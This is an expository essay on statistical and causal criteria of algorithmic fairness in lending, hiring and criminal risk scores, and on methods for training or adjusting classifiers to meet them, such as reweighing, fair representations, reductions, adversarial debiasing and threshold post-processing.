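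*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) replaces the data with an estimate of how they would look in a hypothetical world where the sensitive attribute had no unfair effect. Base rates are equal in that world, so the criteria no longer conflict. But a lender using the adjusted data would still be lending in the actual world, where the two groups may repay at different rates. If they do, the conflict returns when the lender's decisions are compared with actual repayments.

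## Whether unequal rates show discrimination

When base rates differ, every useful classifier fails at least one of the criteria, so failing one doesn't by itself prove discrimination. There are stronger reasons for doubt, because a decision-maker that holds everyone to the same standard can fail equality of opportunity even when base rates are equal, and one that discriminates can pass it.

### Two lenders with identical statistics

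Hardt and colleagues proved a limit on their own criterion with a pair of scenarios, which are easiest to picture as two lenders.

One lender scores applicants using their financial record and the language they speak at home. Groups A and B have equally good records among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. Language reveals an applicant's group and has no other connection with repayment. Because group A repays more often, the lender predicts repayment better if it adds a point when an applicant's language suggests group A and deducts a point when it suggests group B. Two applicants with the same record can then score two points apart because they belong to different groups.

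The other lender looks only at wealth. How likely someone is to repay depends on their wealth and not on their group, but group A is richer on average.

Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that scores, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. About 88% of group A and 12% of group B would repay. If each lender approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, each approves 98% of the repayers in group A and 50% of those in group B.

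A test that uses only scores, groups and outcomes must therefore give the same result for both lenders. If the first lender discriminates and the second does not, the test is wrong about one of them. This applies to statistical parity, equality of opportunity, calibration and any other criterion based only on these inputs. Seeing the features doesn't help much. An analyst with all three columns would find that wealth equals the record plus or minus the language point, which is consistent with both explanations. To tell the lenders apart, the analyst has to know what the columns mean and what causes what.

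The first lender can satisfy equalized odds by ignoring language, but the second would have to require less wealth from applicants in group B, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

One can dispute the assumption that the second lender treats nobody unfairly. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes six accounts of why discrimination is wrong, which lead to different conclusions about this lender. If discrimination is wrong because it relies on irrelevant characteristics, or because it expresses prejudice, the lender has done nothing wrong. But it may also be wrong for the lender to compound an earlier injustice, such as discrimination by employers that left group B poorer.

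Hardt and colleagues also think it reasonable to correct the second lender's score. Because wealth predicts repayment imperfectly, the score is more closely related to group than repayment is, and they would rather place the burden of this uncertainty on the lender than on the applicants. Still, someone who condemns both lenders does so for a different reason in each case, and can't learn those reasons from the rates.

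### Different risks and a single cut-off

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates are poor evidence of discrimination because they depend on the mix of people in each group. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's exact probability of repayment and approves everyone above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 with a 90% chance, 500 with 30% | 500 with a 60% chance, 500 with 40% |
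| Would repay | 600 | 500 |
| Approved | 500 | 500 |
| Approved and would repay | 450 | 300 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 40% |
| Precision | 90% | 60% |

The lender applied one cut-off to everybody, and its selection rates are equal. But a person who would repay has a 75% chance of a loan in group A and a 60% chance in group B, where 200 of the repayers looked like slightly bad risks. An auditor who compared true positive rates might wrongly suspect the lender of being too strict with group B, and one who compared precision might wrongly suspect it of being too lenient.

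The general argument assumes that fair treatment means holding everyone to the same standard, here a single cut-off applied to accurate estimates of risk. Groups usually differ in how risk is distributed among their members, so a single cut-off usually produces unequal error rates. We should therefore expect unequal error rates from a fair decision-maker, and equalizing them usually requires different standards for different groups. To equalize the true positive rates in the example, the lender could approve about 188 people in group B who have only a 40% chance of repaying, or refuse 100 people in group A who have a 90% chance.

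Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A lender's bias shows in how it treats people at the margin, close to the cut-off, but error rates are averages that include people far from the cut-off.

Corbett-Davies and Goel use COMPAS data from Broward County to illustrate the problem. In these data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. They suppose that a court should detain anyone with at least a 25% risk. The best way to equalize false positive rates would then be to detain white defendants with a risk of at least 17% and Black defendants with a risk of at least 31%. (The paper swaps these two figures, but only this order fits its explanation.) The court would detain some white defendants below the 25% threshold and release some Black defendants above it, whose victims would mostly come from their own communities.

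The same paper disputes the idea that a high error rate shows that a model has too little information about a group. In the Broward data, the model gave a random reoffender a higher score than a random non-reoffender 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% of the time among white defendants. The scores were therefore about equally informative for both races, even though the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel then made the scores of Black defendants less informative by averaging high and low risks together. When the false positive rates became equal, the model scored the Black reoffender higher only 57% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

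A false positive rate can also fall while a group's situation gets worse. Suppose a court detains 200 of the 1,000 defendants in a group who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. If the police then arrest another 1,000 members of the group for minor drug offences, and the court releases them all because they are low-risk, the rate falls to 10%.

Better predictions may not make the rates equal. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt show in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that ordinary training produces calibrated scores in many settings. They also show that as these scores approach the best possible ones, they violate statistical parity and equalized odds more strongly. A perfect predictor does satisfy equalized odds, but the best score that the available features allow is usually far from perfect.

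The argument from risk distributions is convincing if the risk estimates are as good as they should be, but a person's estimated chance of repaying depends on what the lender knows about them. The applicants in group B may have estimated chances near 50% because the lender has little information about them. If better records would separate them into 500 people with a 90% chance of repaying and 500 with a 10% chance, the same cut-off would approve 90% of the repayers in group B. In that case, the 15-point gap was caused by the lender's lack of information, which led it to refuse loans to some repayers in group B.

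A lender can also discriminate by deliberately ignoring relevant information. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to avoid Black applicants and judges everyone only by postcode. Suppose 1,000 Black applicants live in areas where 45% of applicants of either race repay. Half of the 1,000 have an 80% chance of repaying, and the other half have a 10% chance. The bank scores them all at 0.45. With a cut-off of 50%, it refuses all 1,000, including the 500 good risks. If it approves white applicants who live elsewhere, it fails both statistical parity and equality of opportunity, even though its scores are calibrated.

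Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single cut-off is not always right. For example, a mistake may harm one group more than another, or a college may want a diverse class because students learn from each other.

### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a similar argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021), using an example that raises no doubts about data, history or missing information. Each person receives a random coin labelled with its probability of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the labelled probability as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. The coins land heads at exactly the rates given on their labels.

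| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The argument has three premises:

- The algorithm is perfectly fair. It uses only the relevant fact about each person and ignores the rooms.
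- It violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, including statistical parity and equal error rates, although the base rates are equal.
- If a criterion is necessary for fairness, every fair algorithm satisfies it.

Therefore, none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness. Calibration is the only criterion that the algorithm cannot violate. Hedden finds it plausible that fairness requires calibration, because without it the same score would be evidence of different things in different groups, but the coin example does not prove that calibration is necessary.

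Hedden allows that a violation may be some evidence of unfairness, and does not claim that rooms are like races. The evidence could be quite good. If someone randomly divided these 40 people into two rooms of 20, exactly this set of people would end up in room A about once in 138 billion attempts. One possible case, however unlikely, is enough to refute a claim that something is necessary. But if two large groups differed this much in practice, it would be reasonable to suspect that something other than chance had sorted them.

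Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the algorithm in the example is unusual. A coin's bias can be learned by tossing that coin many times, but the same defendant can't be released a thousand times to see how often they reoffend, so a tool such as COMPAS learns from other defendants. They argue that this difference matters morally. If an insurer charges a careful driver more because other people of the same age drive badly, the driver can complain about being judged by other people's behaviour. They think such predictions are wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. A large public benefit might outweigh it, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes also falls proportionately on different groups. Equalized odds could be what makes the harm proportionate, in which case it might be necessary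 for predictions that rely on other people's data, even though it is unnecessary for coins.

This reply shows that Hedden's example leaves the question open for most real systems. It doesn't establish that equalized odds is necessary for those systems to be fair, and Viganò and colleagues don't say that it does. Whether people have a claim to be treated as individuals is also disputed. Frederick Schauer, whom they discuss, argued that judging people on individual evidence requires generalizations too. Viganò and colleagues answer that generalizing from a driver's own record differs from generalizing from other drivers' records. But an insurer that had seen only one driver's record would have little idea how well past accidents predict future ones.

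Others question calibration instead. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and sees little reason to judge algorithms differently. But calibration seems to matter in at least one real case. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, COMPAS ignored sex, and women in Broward County with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. These women reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who treated equal scores equally would have been harsher on women than on men who were just as risky.

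### Hellman's defence of error rates

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that calibration and predictive parity are usually the wrong tests of fairness, because they concern what a judge should believe about a defendant rather than what the judge does. A judge with the right beliefs must still decide how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime. This is a moral choice, and a judge who makes it differently for different groups treats them unequally.

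Hellman therefore looks at the balance between the two kinds of error, which Hedden expresses as the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, this ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%).

However, the ratio can differ between groups even if the decision-maker weighs the errors the same way for both. The lender with exact probabilities used the same cut-off for both groups, but its ratio is 0.5 in group A (12.5% to 25%) and 1 in group B (40% to 40%). Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfair in itself.

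This is a more modest claim than the one Hedden refutes, and I find it hard to reject. A defendant who would not reoffend, but looks risky because similar people reoffended, loses their liberty because of other people's behaviour. A court might be justified in detaining that person, but if such mistakes fall mostly on one group, the court should at least have to explain why it couldn't have avoided more of them.

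### Gaps hidden in subgroups

Passing a criterion proves less than it seems to when people belong to several groups at once. Suppose that a lender has 250 applicants in each of four subgroups and approves them at these rates:

| | Black applicants | White applicants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Men | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Both | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The lender satisfies statistical parity for sex and for race, but white women are three times as likely to get a loan as Black women. If the percentages were true positive rates, the lender would satisfy equality of opportunity for sex and for race despite the same difference. In 2018, Michael Kearns and co-authors named this problem fairness gerrymandering.

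A similar problem has arisen in discrimination lawsuits. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) describe Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of failed lawsuits by Black women against employers. The women could not show sex discrimination because the employers did not treat white women the same way, and could not show race discrimination because Black men were not affected.

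There are soon too many combinations for an auditor to check. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 subgroups, and with 10,240 applicants the average subgroup has only ten members. If each subgroup had exactly ten members and the lender approved everyone with the same 40% probability, about 170 subgroups would have an approval rate of 20% or less by chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that many of the violations auditors find in such small groups are essentially noise. Ferrara proposes tests that adapt to the size of the subgroup and report the smallest gap they could detect. If a subgroup is too small, the auditor learns that there is too little data to decide, which is better than wrongly finding or ruling out a violation.

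Kearns and co-authors dealt with small subgroups by multiplying each subgroup's gap by its share of the population. Black women in the table are 20 points below the overall approval rate and make up a quarter of the applicants, so their weighted gap is 5 points. With the same 20-point gap, a subgroup that made up 1% of the applicants would have a weighted gap of 0.2 points. This weighting makes the audit statistically manageable, but severe mistreatment of a very small group can still pass. Searching a large family of subgroups for the largest gap is also computationally hard in the worst case, although Kearns and co-authors found methods that worked in practice.

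Biases can also cancel out within a single group. A hiring model could give women more credit than men for a degree but less for experience, and still select both sexes at the same rate. To detect this, Ferrara calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision and trains a second model to predict people's sex from these contributions. If it predicts better than chance, the features contributed differently to decisions about men and women. But that difference might be legitimate. For the lender that considers only wealth, the second model could predict an applicant's group because one group is richer.

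### Causal and counterfactual criteria

Since the rates alone cannot separate the two lenders in Hardt and colleagues' scenarios, some researchers include the causes in the definition of fairness. In 2017, Matt Kusner and co-authors proposed counterfactual fairness, which requires a person to get the same decision in the actual world as in a world where they belonged to a different group. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, in the 2023 rewrite of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, state it roughly like this:

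P(Ŷ(s′) = 1 \| X) = P(Ŷ = 1 \| X), for every group s′

Here Ŷ(s′) is the decision a person would have received if their sensitive attribute had been s′, and X includes their actual group. Changing the group also changes whatever the group affects. If race affects schooling, and schooling affects test scores, the counterfactual applicant has had a different education and gets a different score.

Counterfactual fairness can be too strict. If belonging to group B makes people poorer, it would fail both lenders, because changing an applicant's group would change their wealth and therefore the decision. A more flexible criterion, path-specific fairness, prohibits only the effects of the sensitive attribute along illegitimate paths. An auditor could permit the path through wealth and prohibit the path through language. The criterion would then pass the second lender and fail the first, which no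 test that uses only scores, groups and outcomes can do.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate path-specific fairness with a college admissions example in which race affects the quality of an applicant's education. A better education raises test scores by preparing students for college, and it may also give them coaching that raises their scores without improving their preparation. Suppose an applicant scored 600 but, as a member of another race, would have gained 30 points from better preparation and 20 from coaching. Counterfactual fairness compares the college's decision at 600 with its decision at 650. If the college regards only the coaching path as illegitimate, path-specific fairness compares the decisions at 600 and 620. Both definitions average the comparison over similar applicants, so a changed decision for one applicant is not enough to show that either is violated.

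Nobody observes the 620 or the 650, so an auditor has to make several assumptions to calculate them:

- The auditor's diagram of what causes what is correct and leaves out no important cause.
- The auditor knows how strong each effect is, including effects on things that nobody measured, such as preparation.
- It makes sense to talk about changing a person's race while keeping other things about them the same.
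- The auditor has correctly decided which paths are legitimate, which is a moral judgement.

The assumption about changing race is especially contentious. Some statisticians hold that something can be a cause only if it can be manipulated, and it is unclear what it would mean for the same person to have been another race since birth. Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by asking the narrower question of whether an employer responds differently when they change the name on a job application to suggest a different race. This can show that the employer discriminates directly, but not whether the qualifications on the application reflect earlier discrimination.

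Other causal criteria still compare error rates but define the outcome differently. Being admitted to a college can affect whether someone graduates, so the recorded outcome depends partly on the decision being tested. Counterfactual equalized odds compares groups' error rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and separately among those who would not. A test of lending decisions already does this if it defines the true outcome as whether an applicant would repay if given a loan.

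Corbett-Davies and colleagues think these criteria make poor rules for designing a policy. They prove that one prominent causal definition would require a college to admit all applicants with the same probability, regardless of their qualifications. Causal reasoning is more useful for investigating a gap, because the auditor has to write down the assumptions that a comparison of rates leaves unstated, and other people can then dispute them.

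### What an auditor can do with a gap

Hardt and colleagues recommend using their criterion to find and measure possible problems that need further investigation, and they do not treat a violation as proof of unfairness. The same advice suits statistical parity. An auditor can compare selection rates when outcomes are missing or labels are untrustworthy, and true positive rates when reliable outcomes exist for both refused and approved applicants.

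*Relative notions of fairness* suggests looking for unequal outcomes to uncover deliberate discrimination through proxies, such as using first names to exclude women. The auditor would then examine how the decision-maker chose its features and whether they serve its stated purpose. Ferrara describes a method for an outsider who can see only a ranking and the applicants' features. It tests whether the ranking still depends on group among people with the same relevant qualifications, though someone must still decide which qualifications are relevant.

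Suppose an auditor finds the 15-point gap in true positive rates at the lender that approves everyone above 50%. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation. The auditor can check whether applicants with the same score repay equally often in both groups, and whether the lender uses the same cut-off for both. If the cut-off is the same, the gap comes from the scores, and the auditor should ask why nobody in group B scores above 60%. Perhaps the lender never looked at rent payments, and many people in group B pay their rent reliably but have never had a credit card. The lender could then collect this information, rescore the applicants and see whether the gap shrinks. If no obtainable information improves the predictions, the gap is not evidence against the lender. Selection rates are 50% in both groups, so comparing only those would have given the auditor no reason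 to ask about rent.

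## How a classifier is trained or adjusted to meet a criterion

If better information does not close a gap, or a lender does not want to wait for it, the lender can change the training data, change how the algorithm learns from them, or keep the trained model and change how its scores become decisions. The choice affects which criteria the classifier can meet and whether the lender has to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision.

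### Changing the training data

Kamiran and Calders reasoned that a classifier would probably have a smaller gap in selection rates if its training data had no such gap. They illustrated their methods with the employer that hired four of five men and two of five women.

One method, relabelling, changes some of the recorded decisions. The employer first trains a model to estimate each applicant's chance of getting a job. Among the women it rejected, the highest estimate is 40%, and among the men it hired, the lowest is 69%. It relabels that woman as hired and that man as rejected, so the records now show three hires out of five for each sex. The number of swaps needed is

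gap × number of men × number of women / total = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1

Swapping the labels of borderline cases disturbs the data least, and Kamiran and Calders think discrimination is most likely to have determined the outcome in such cases. But nobody knows whether it did so in these two cases, and the man may simply have been a good candidate.

Reweighing keeps every label and changes how much each record counts. The weight of a record is the share of such records there would be if sex and hiring were independent, divided by their actual share:

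weight = P(S) × P(Y) / P(S, Y)

Half of the ten applicants are women, and the employer hired six of the ten. If hiring were independent of sex, hired women would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data. They are 20%, so each hired woman counts 1.5 times in training.

| | People | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
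| Rejected men | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Hired women | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Rejected women | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |

With these weights, the hiring rate is 60% for both sexes. During training, a mistake about the rejected man counts three times as much as one about a rejected woman. Some algorithms cannot use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also tried duplicating and deleting records in the same proportions. When they duplicated and deleted borderline records, the gap of a decision tree on the American census data fell from 16.48 points to 3.32.

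However, balanced training data do not guarantee balanced predictions, as the ten applicants show. Three men and one woman applied for board positions, two men and one woman for jobs in healthcare, and three women for jobs in education. Suppose the employer trains a rule that uses only the type of job. In the weighted records, hires outweigh rejections for the board (3.75 hired, none rejected) and, narrowly, for healthcare (2.25 hired, 2 rejected), while everyone who applied in education was rejected. The most accurate rule therefore hires all five men and two of the five women, a gap of 60 percentage points in hiring rates, although the weighted data have no gap.

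Reweighing removed the link between sex and hiring but not the link between sex and type of job, and type of job still predicts hiring. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) tested reweighing on four data sets and found that it often left substantial gaps.

Both methods aim at statistical parity. Neither has an obvious version for equality of opportunity, because that criterion compares true positive rates. Labels treated as predictions of themselves have a true positive rate of 100% in every group, so there is no difference between groups to remove.

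### Representations that hide the group

A developer can also alter the features. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replace each person's features with a new description that preserves as much information as possible while hiding the person's group. In their method, the description is one of a limited number of codes, which the system assigns with some randomness. Course slides from the University of Toronto state the condition for hiding the group:

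P(Z = k \| S = A) = P(Z = k \| S = B), for every code k

If every code is equally common in both groups, any rule that uses only the codes satisfies statistical parity, whatever the rule is for. If the proportions differ, the total variation distance between them limits the statistical parity gap. Suppose group A's members are spread over three codes in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20%, and group B's in the proportions 45%, 30% and 25%. The distance is 0.05, so no decision based on the codes alone can have a gap of more than 5 percentage points.

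Fair representations appeal to organisations that share data with others and cannot control how it is used. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) designs representations for this situation, with separate training objectives for statistical parity, equalized odds and equality of opportunity. Statistical parity gives the broadest protection. To guarantee equalized odds, each representation must be equally common across groups among people with the same true outcome, so the organisation has to know in advance which outcome the recipient will predict. Any of these guarantees fails if the recipient adds back a feature such as a postcode.

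### Why training needs a smooth stand-in

It is hard to train a classifier by minimising its errors while also penalising the gap or keeping it below a limit. Most algorithms improve a model through many small changes to its weights, each in whatever direction reduces the loss. But a selection rate depends on a count of people, so it stays the same if a small change moves nobody across the threshold. The algorithm then can't use the rate to determine which direction would reduce the gap.

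Zafar, Gomez Rogriguez and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Fair Classifiers*, point out a further problem. The ratio of selection rates is not a convex function of the weights, which means that an algorithm can get stuck far from the best solution. They therefore replaced each decision with the applicant's signed distance from the decision boundary, d(x), which is positive for people the model approves and negative for people it refuses. They then limited the covariance between this distance and the sensitive attribute:

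−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − s̄) d(xᵢ) ≤ c

Here sᵢ is 1 for a person in group A and 0 for a person in group B, s̄ is the average of these values, and N is the number of people. If the groups are equally large, the covariance is a quarter of the difference between the groups' average distances. Setting c to zero therefore makes the average distances equal, and a larger c allows some difference in order to gain accuracy.

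For a model such as logistic regression, the distance is a weighted sum of the features. The limit on the covariance is then linear in the weights, so the problem stays convex and standard software can find the best solution. Zafar and colleagues also reverse the problem, letting the developer limit the loss of accuracy and minimizing the covariance within that limit. The constraint as written serves statistical parity. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) explains that the same substitution serves equality of opportunity if the algorithm applies it only to people whose true outcome is positive.

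A model can satisfy the stand-in and still fail the criterion. Suppose each group has 100 applicants at these distances from the boundary:

| | Approved | Refused | Average distance | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 people at +1 | 10 people at −9 | 0 | 90% |
| Group B | 10 people at +9 | 90 people at −1 | 0 | 10% |

The covariance is zero, but the statistical parity gap is 80 points. Zafar and colleagues found that in practice a smaller covariance came with more equal selection rates, so covariance often works as a stand-in for statistical parity. But *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg, 2020) showed that a surprisingly unfair model can satisfy many of the stand-ins in use.

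A classifier can give two groups the same average predicted probability and still select them at different rates. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, analyse a simple model in which the two averages are equal. In one version, both are 40%. In group A, 32% of people have a probability of 62.5% and the rest have about 29%. In group B, 34% have a probability of 47% and the rest have about 36%. A lender that approves everyone above 50% would therefore approve 32% of group A and nobody in group B.

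Kamishima and colleagues modified an existing method so that its penalty measured the final decisions instead of the probabilities. The gap fell drastically, but the new penalty had no usable gradient, so they had to train the model with a search method that does not need one.

### Turning the criterion into prices

Agarwal and colleagues work directly with the gap in decisions between groups. They assign a penalty to approvals in each group, then use an ordinary learning algorithm to minimise the total loss.

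Suppose the two groups are the same size and each mistake adds 1 to the loss. To reduce a gap in selection rates that favours group A, the lender adds 0.2 to the loss for every approval in group A and subtracts 0.2 for every approval in group B.

| Training example | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Cheaper decision | Weight of the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 0.2 | 1 | Approve | 0.8 |
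| Group A, would default | 1.2 | 0 | Refuse | 1.2 |
| Group B, would repay | −0.2 | 1 | Approve | 1.2 |
| Group B, would default | 0.8 | 0 | Refuse | 0.8 |

The weight is the difference between the two costs. Any algorithm that accepts weighted examples can train on this table, and it needs no information about groups or fairness. If the charge rises above 1, refusing a repayer in group A has a lower cost than approving one, so the label flips. The method can therefore both reweigh and relabel the data, but it bases these changes on the classifier's decisions, not on the gap in the original labels.

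The lender does not know the right penalty in advance, so it trains a classifier without one, measures the gap, raises the penalty for the group that the classifier selects too often, and trains again. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a game between one player who chooses the classifier and another who chooses the penalties. After enough rounds, the average of all the classifiers is close to the best solution. To use the average, the lender picks one of the classifiers at random for each decision. This can balance the groups even when no single classifier does. If one classifier selects group A 4 percentage points more often than group B, and another selects it 4 points less often, a coin toss between them gives equal selection rates.

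A lender that doesn't want to make random decisions can try a range of penalties for violating the criterion and keep the best single classifier. This is practical for two groups. With four groups, the search covers three dimensions for statistical parity and six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation.

The charges can also depend on the true outcome. For equality of opportunity, the lender applies them only to people who would repay. For equalized odds, it sets separate charges for repayers and defaulters. The method cannot enforce predictive parity, because that criterion concerns the people a classifier selects, and each new classifier selects different people.

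Agarwal and colleagues prove that the result has close to the lowest error possible for the chosen family of rules, and that its gap on new applicants is close to the lender's limit. How close depends on the number of training examples in each group. For common types of model, the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of that number, so it is ten times as large for a group with 100 examples as for one with 10,000. They also assume that the algorithm finds the best classifier for each set of weights. Practical algorithms such as logistic regression minimise a smooth stand-in for the number of mistakes, so the earlier difficulty partly remains.

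### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training replaces the fixed penalty with a second model. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) trains a predictor to predict the outcome and an adversary to infer each person's group from the prediction. Training adjusts the predictor to increase its own accuracy and reduce the adversary's.

The criterion depends on what the adversary receives:

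- For statistical parity, it receives only the prediction.
- For equalized odds, it also receives the true outcome, so it gains nothing from differences between the groups' base rates.
- For equality of opportunity, it receives only the prediction, but the training uses only people whose true outcome is positive.

The adversary has to see a smooth score, because a yes-or-no decision would not show how a small change in the predictor affects it. At each step, the algorithm changes the predictor's weights, W, in the direction opposite to

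∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

where L_P and L_A are the losses of the predictor and the adversary, and ∇ is the slope with respect to W. The leading term makes the predictor more accurate. The middle term removes whatever part of that change lies along the adversary's slope, so that it does not help the adversary. The last term makes the adversary worse, and the developer sets its strength, α.

Zhang and colleagues use simulated data to show the effect of adversarial training for statistical parity. A measurement u is on average one unit higher in group 1 than in group 0, and r is the person's group, 0 or 1. An ordinary logistic regression predicts a probability of about σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ converts any number into a probability, so it favours group 1 through both u and r. After adversarial training, the probability is about σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6). The model subtracts one unit from u for everyone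 in group 1, which cancels the group's average advantage in u, whereas deleting r would have left that advantage in place.

But the model achieves parity by giving people with the same measurement different probabilities depending on their group. If u is 1, a person in group 0 gets a probability of 77% and a person in group 1 gets 65%. If u is the right measure of who is similar, this is the conflict with individual fairness that Xu and Strohmer analysed.

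If an adversary that makes the best possible use of the predictions still cannot beat a guess based on the groups' sizes, the predictions must be independent of group. A weak adversary's failure shows much less. For example, an adversary that can detect only linear relationships would miss the 80-point gap in the table above, because both groups have the same average. Zhang and colleagues' proof that training reaches the desired result relies on conditions that neural networks usually violate, and they acknowledge that training can be hard to stabilise. On American census data, their model came within about one percentage point of equalized odds.

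### Adjusting the decisions afterwards

Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model as it is. Their method needs only the model's output and each person's group, plus a sample with true outcomes when the lender sets the rule. The method is easiest to follow on a plot of the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis). A perfect classifier is in the top left corner, and classifiers that decide by lottery lie on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right.

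Suppose that half of the applicants in each group would repay a loan and that the lender's model gives only yes-or-no answers. The model has a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 55% in group A, and rates of 30% and 90% in group B. For each group, the lender can follow the model, do the opposite, approve everyone or refuse everyone. On a plot of true positive rate against false positive rate, these four policies are the corners of a four-sided region. The lender can reach any point in that region by choosing among the policies at random, but no rule that uses only the model's answer and the applicant's group can reach a point outside it.

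Equalized odds requires the same point for both groups, so that point must lie where their regions overlap. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the best such point has a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 60%. To reach it in group A, the lender approves everyone the model classifies as positive plus a random one in nine of the others. In group B, it refuses a random third of the people the model classifies as positive. Mistakes among 2,000 applicants rise from 475 to 600.

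These lotteries are hard to explain to applicants, because someone in group B whom the model favours can be refused a loan purely by chance. If the model gives a score, the lender has more options, because each threshold gives a different point and all the thresholds together trace a curve for each group. Equalized odds still requires a point that both groups can reach, and if one group's curve is higher there, the lender has to make its decisions for that group less accurate by adding randomness.

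Equality of opportunity requires only that each group's point be at the same height on the graph, so the lender can stay on each group's own curve by using one threshold per group, without a lottery. The lender then has to choose the height. The table gives an example with 500 repayers and 500 defaulters in each group.

| True positive rate in both groups | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B | Mistakes among 2,000 applicants |
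|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 560 |
| 65% | 5% | 20% | 475 |
| 80% | 10% | 40% | 450 |
| 90% | 25% | 60% | 525 |

The best common true positive rate in the table is 80%. Without a fairness requirement, the lender would choose 80% for group A and 65% for group B, and make 425 mistakes. Under equalized odds, the lender would have to use group B's rates for group A as well. Its best option in the table would then be a true positive rate of 65% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, with 550 mistakes.

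To meet statistical parity, the lender sets the thresholds so that each group has the same selection rate. Kamiran and Calders found that group thresholds reduce accuracy much less than changing yes-or-no answers at random, because the thresholds change the model's least certain predictions.

### When adjustment is enough

Hardt and colleagues proved that, if the score is the exact probability of repayment given all the features and the group, no classifier that satisfies the criterion has a lower expected cost than the best one made by adjusting the score.

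If the lender's score is the applicant's exact probability of repayment, the other features add no information about repayment once the score and group are known. The lender can therefore use only the score and group to match the error rates in each group and the expected cost of any fair classifier that uses all the features. To do this, the lender draws a random past applicant with the same group and score and copies the decision the classifier would make for that person. If the score is slightly wrong, the loss is also small, at most about 2.8 times the largest error in the curves' coordinates when costs are no more than 1.

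*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) showed that adjustment can fail badly without such a score. In one version of their example, half of all applicants would repay. Group A contains 95% of the repayers and group B 95% of the defaulters. In both groups, 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters have a steady job.

The most accurate yes-or-no rule approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B. It is right 95% of the time and doesn't consider whether a person has a steady job. Hardt's adjustment uses only the rule's answer and the person's group, which here contain the same information. It can therefore satisfy equalized odds only by approving people at random, with the same probability in both groups, which is right half the time. Approving everyone with a steady job would also satisfy equalized odds, but would be right 90% of the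 time.

The failure disappears if the lender keeps the exact probabilities. In group A, these are about 99% for people with a steady job and 68% for those without one, and in group B they are about 32% and 1%. Thresholds of 80% for group A and 20% for group B approve exactly the people with steady jobs. But Woodworth and colleagues prove that adjusting a score can also fail if the model is restricted, for example to a small number of features. The model may use its limited capacity for the sensitive attribute and lose the information that a fair classifier needs.

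They conclude that the criterion has to be part of training. Their procedure enforces it approximately during training, then adjusts the result on fresh data. It allows a tolerance because small samples rarely permit an exact match. For example, with two repayers in one group and three in the other, the true positive rates can be equal only at 0% or 100%.

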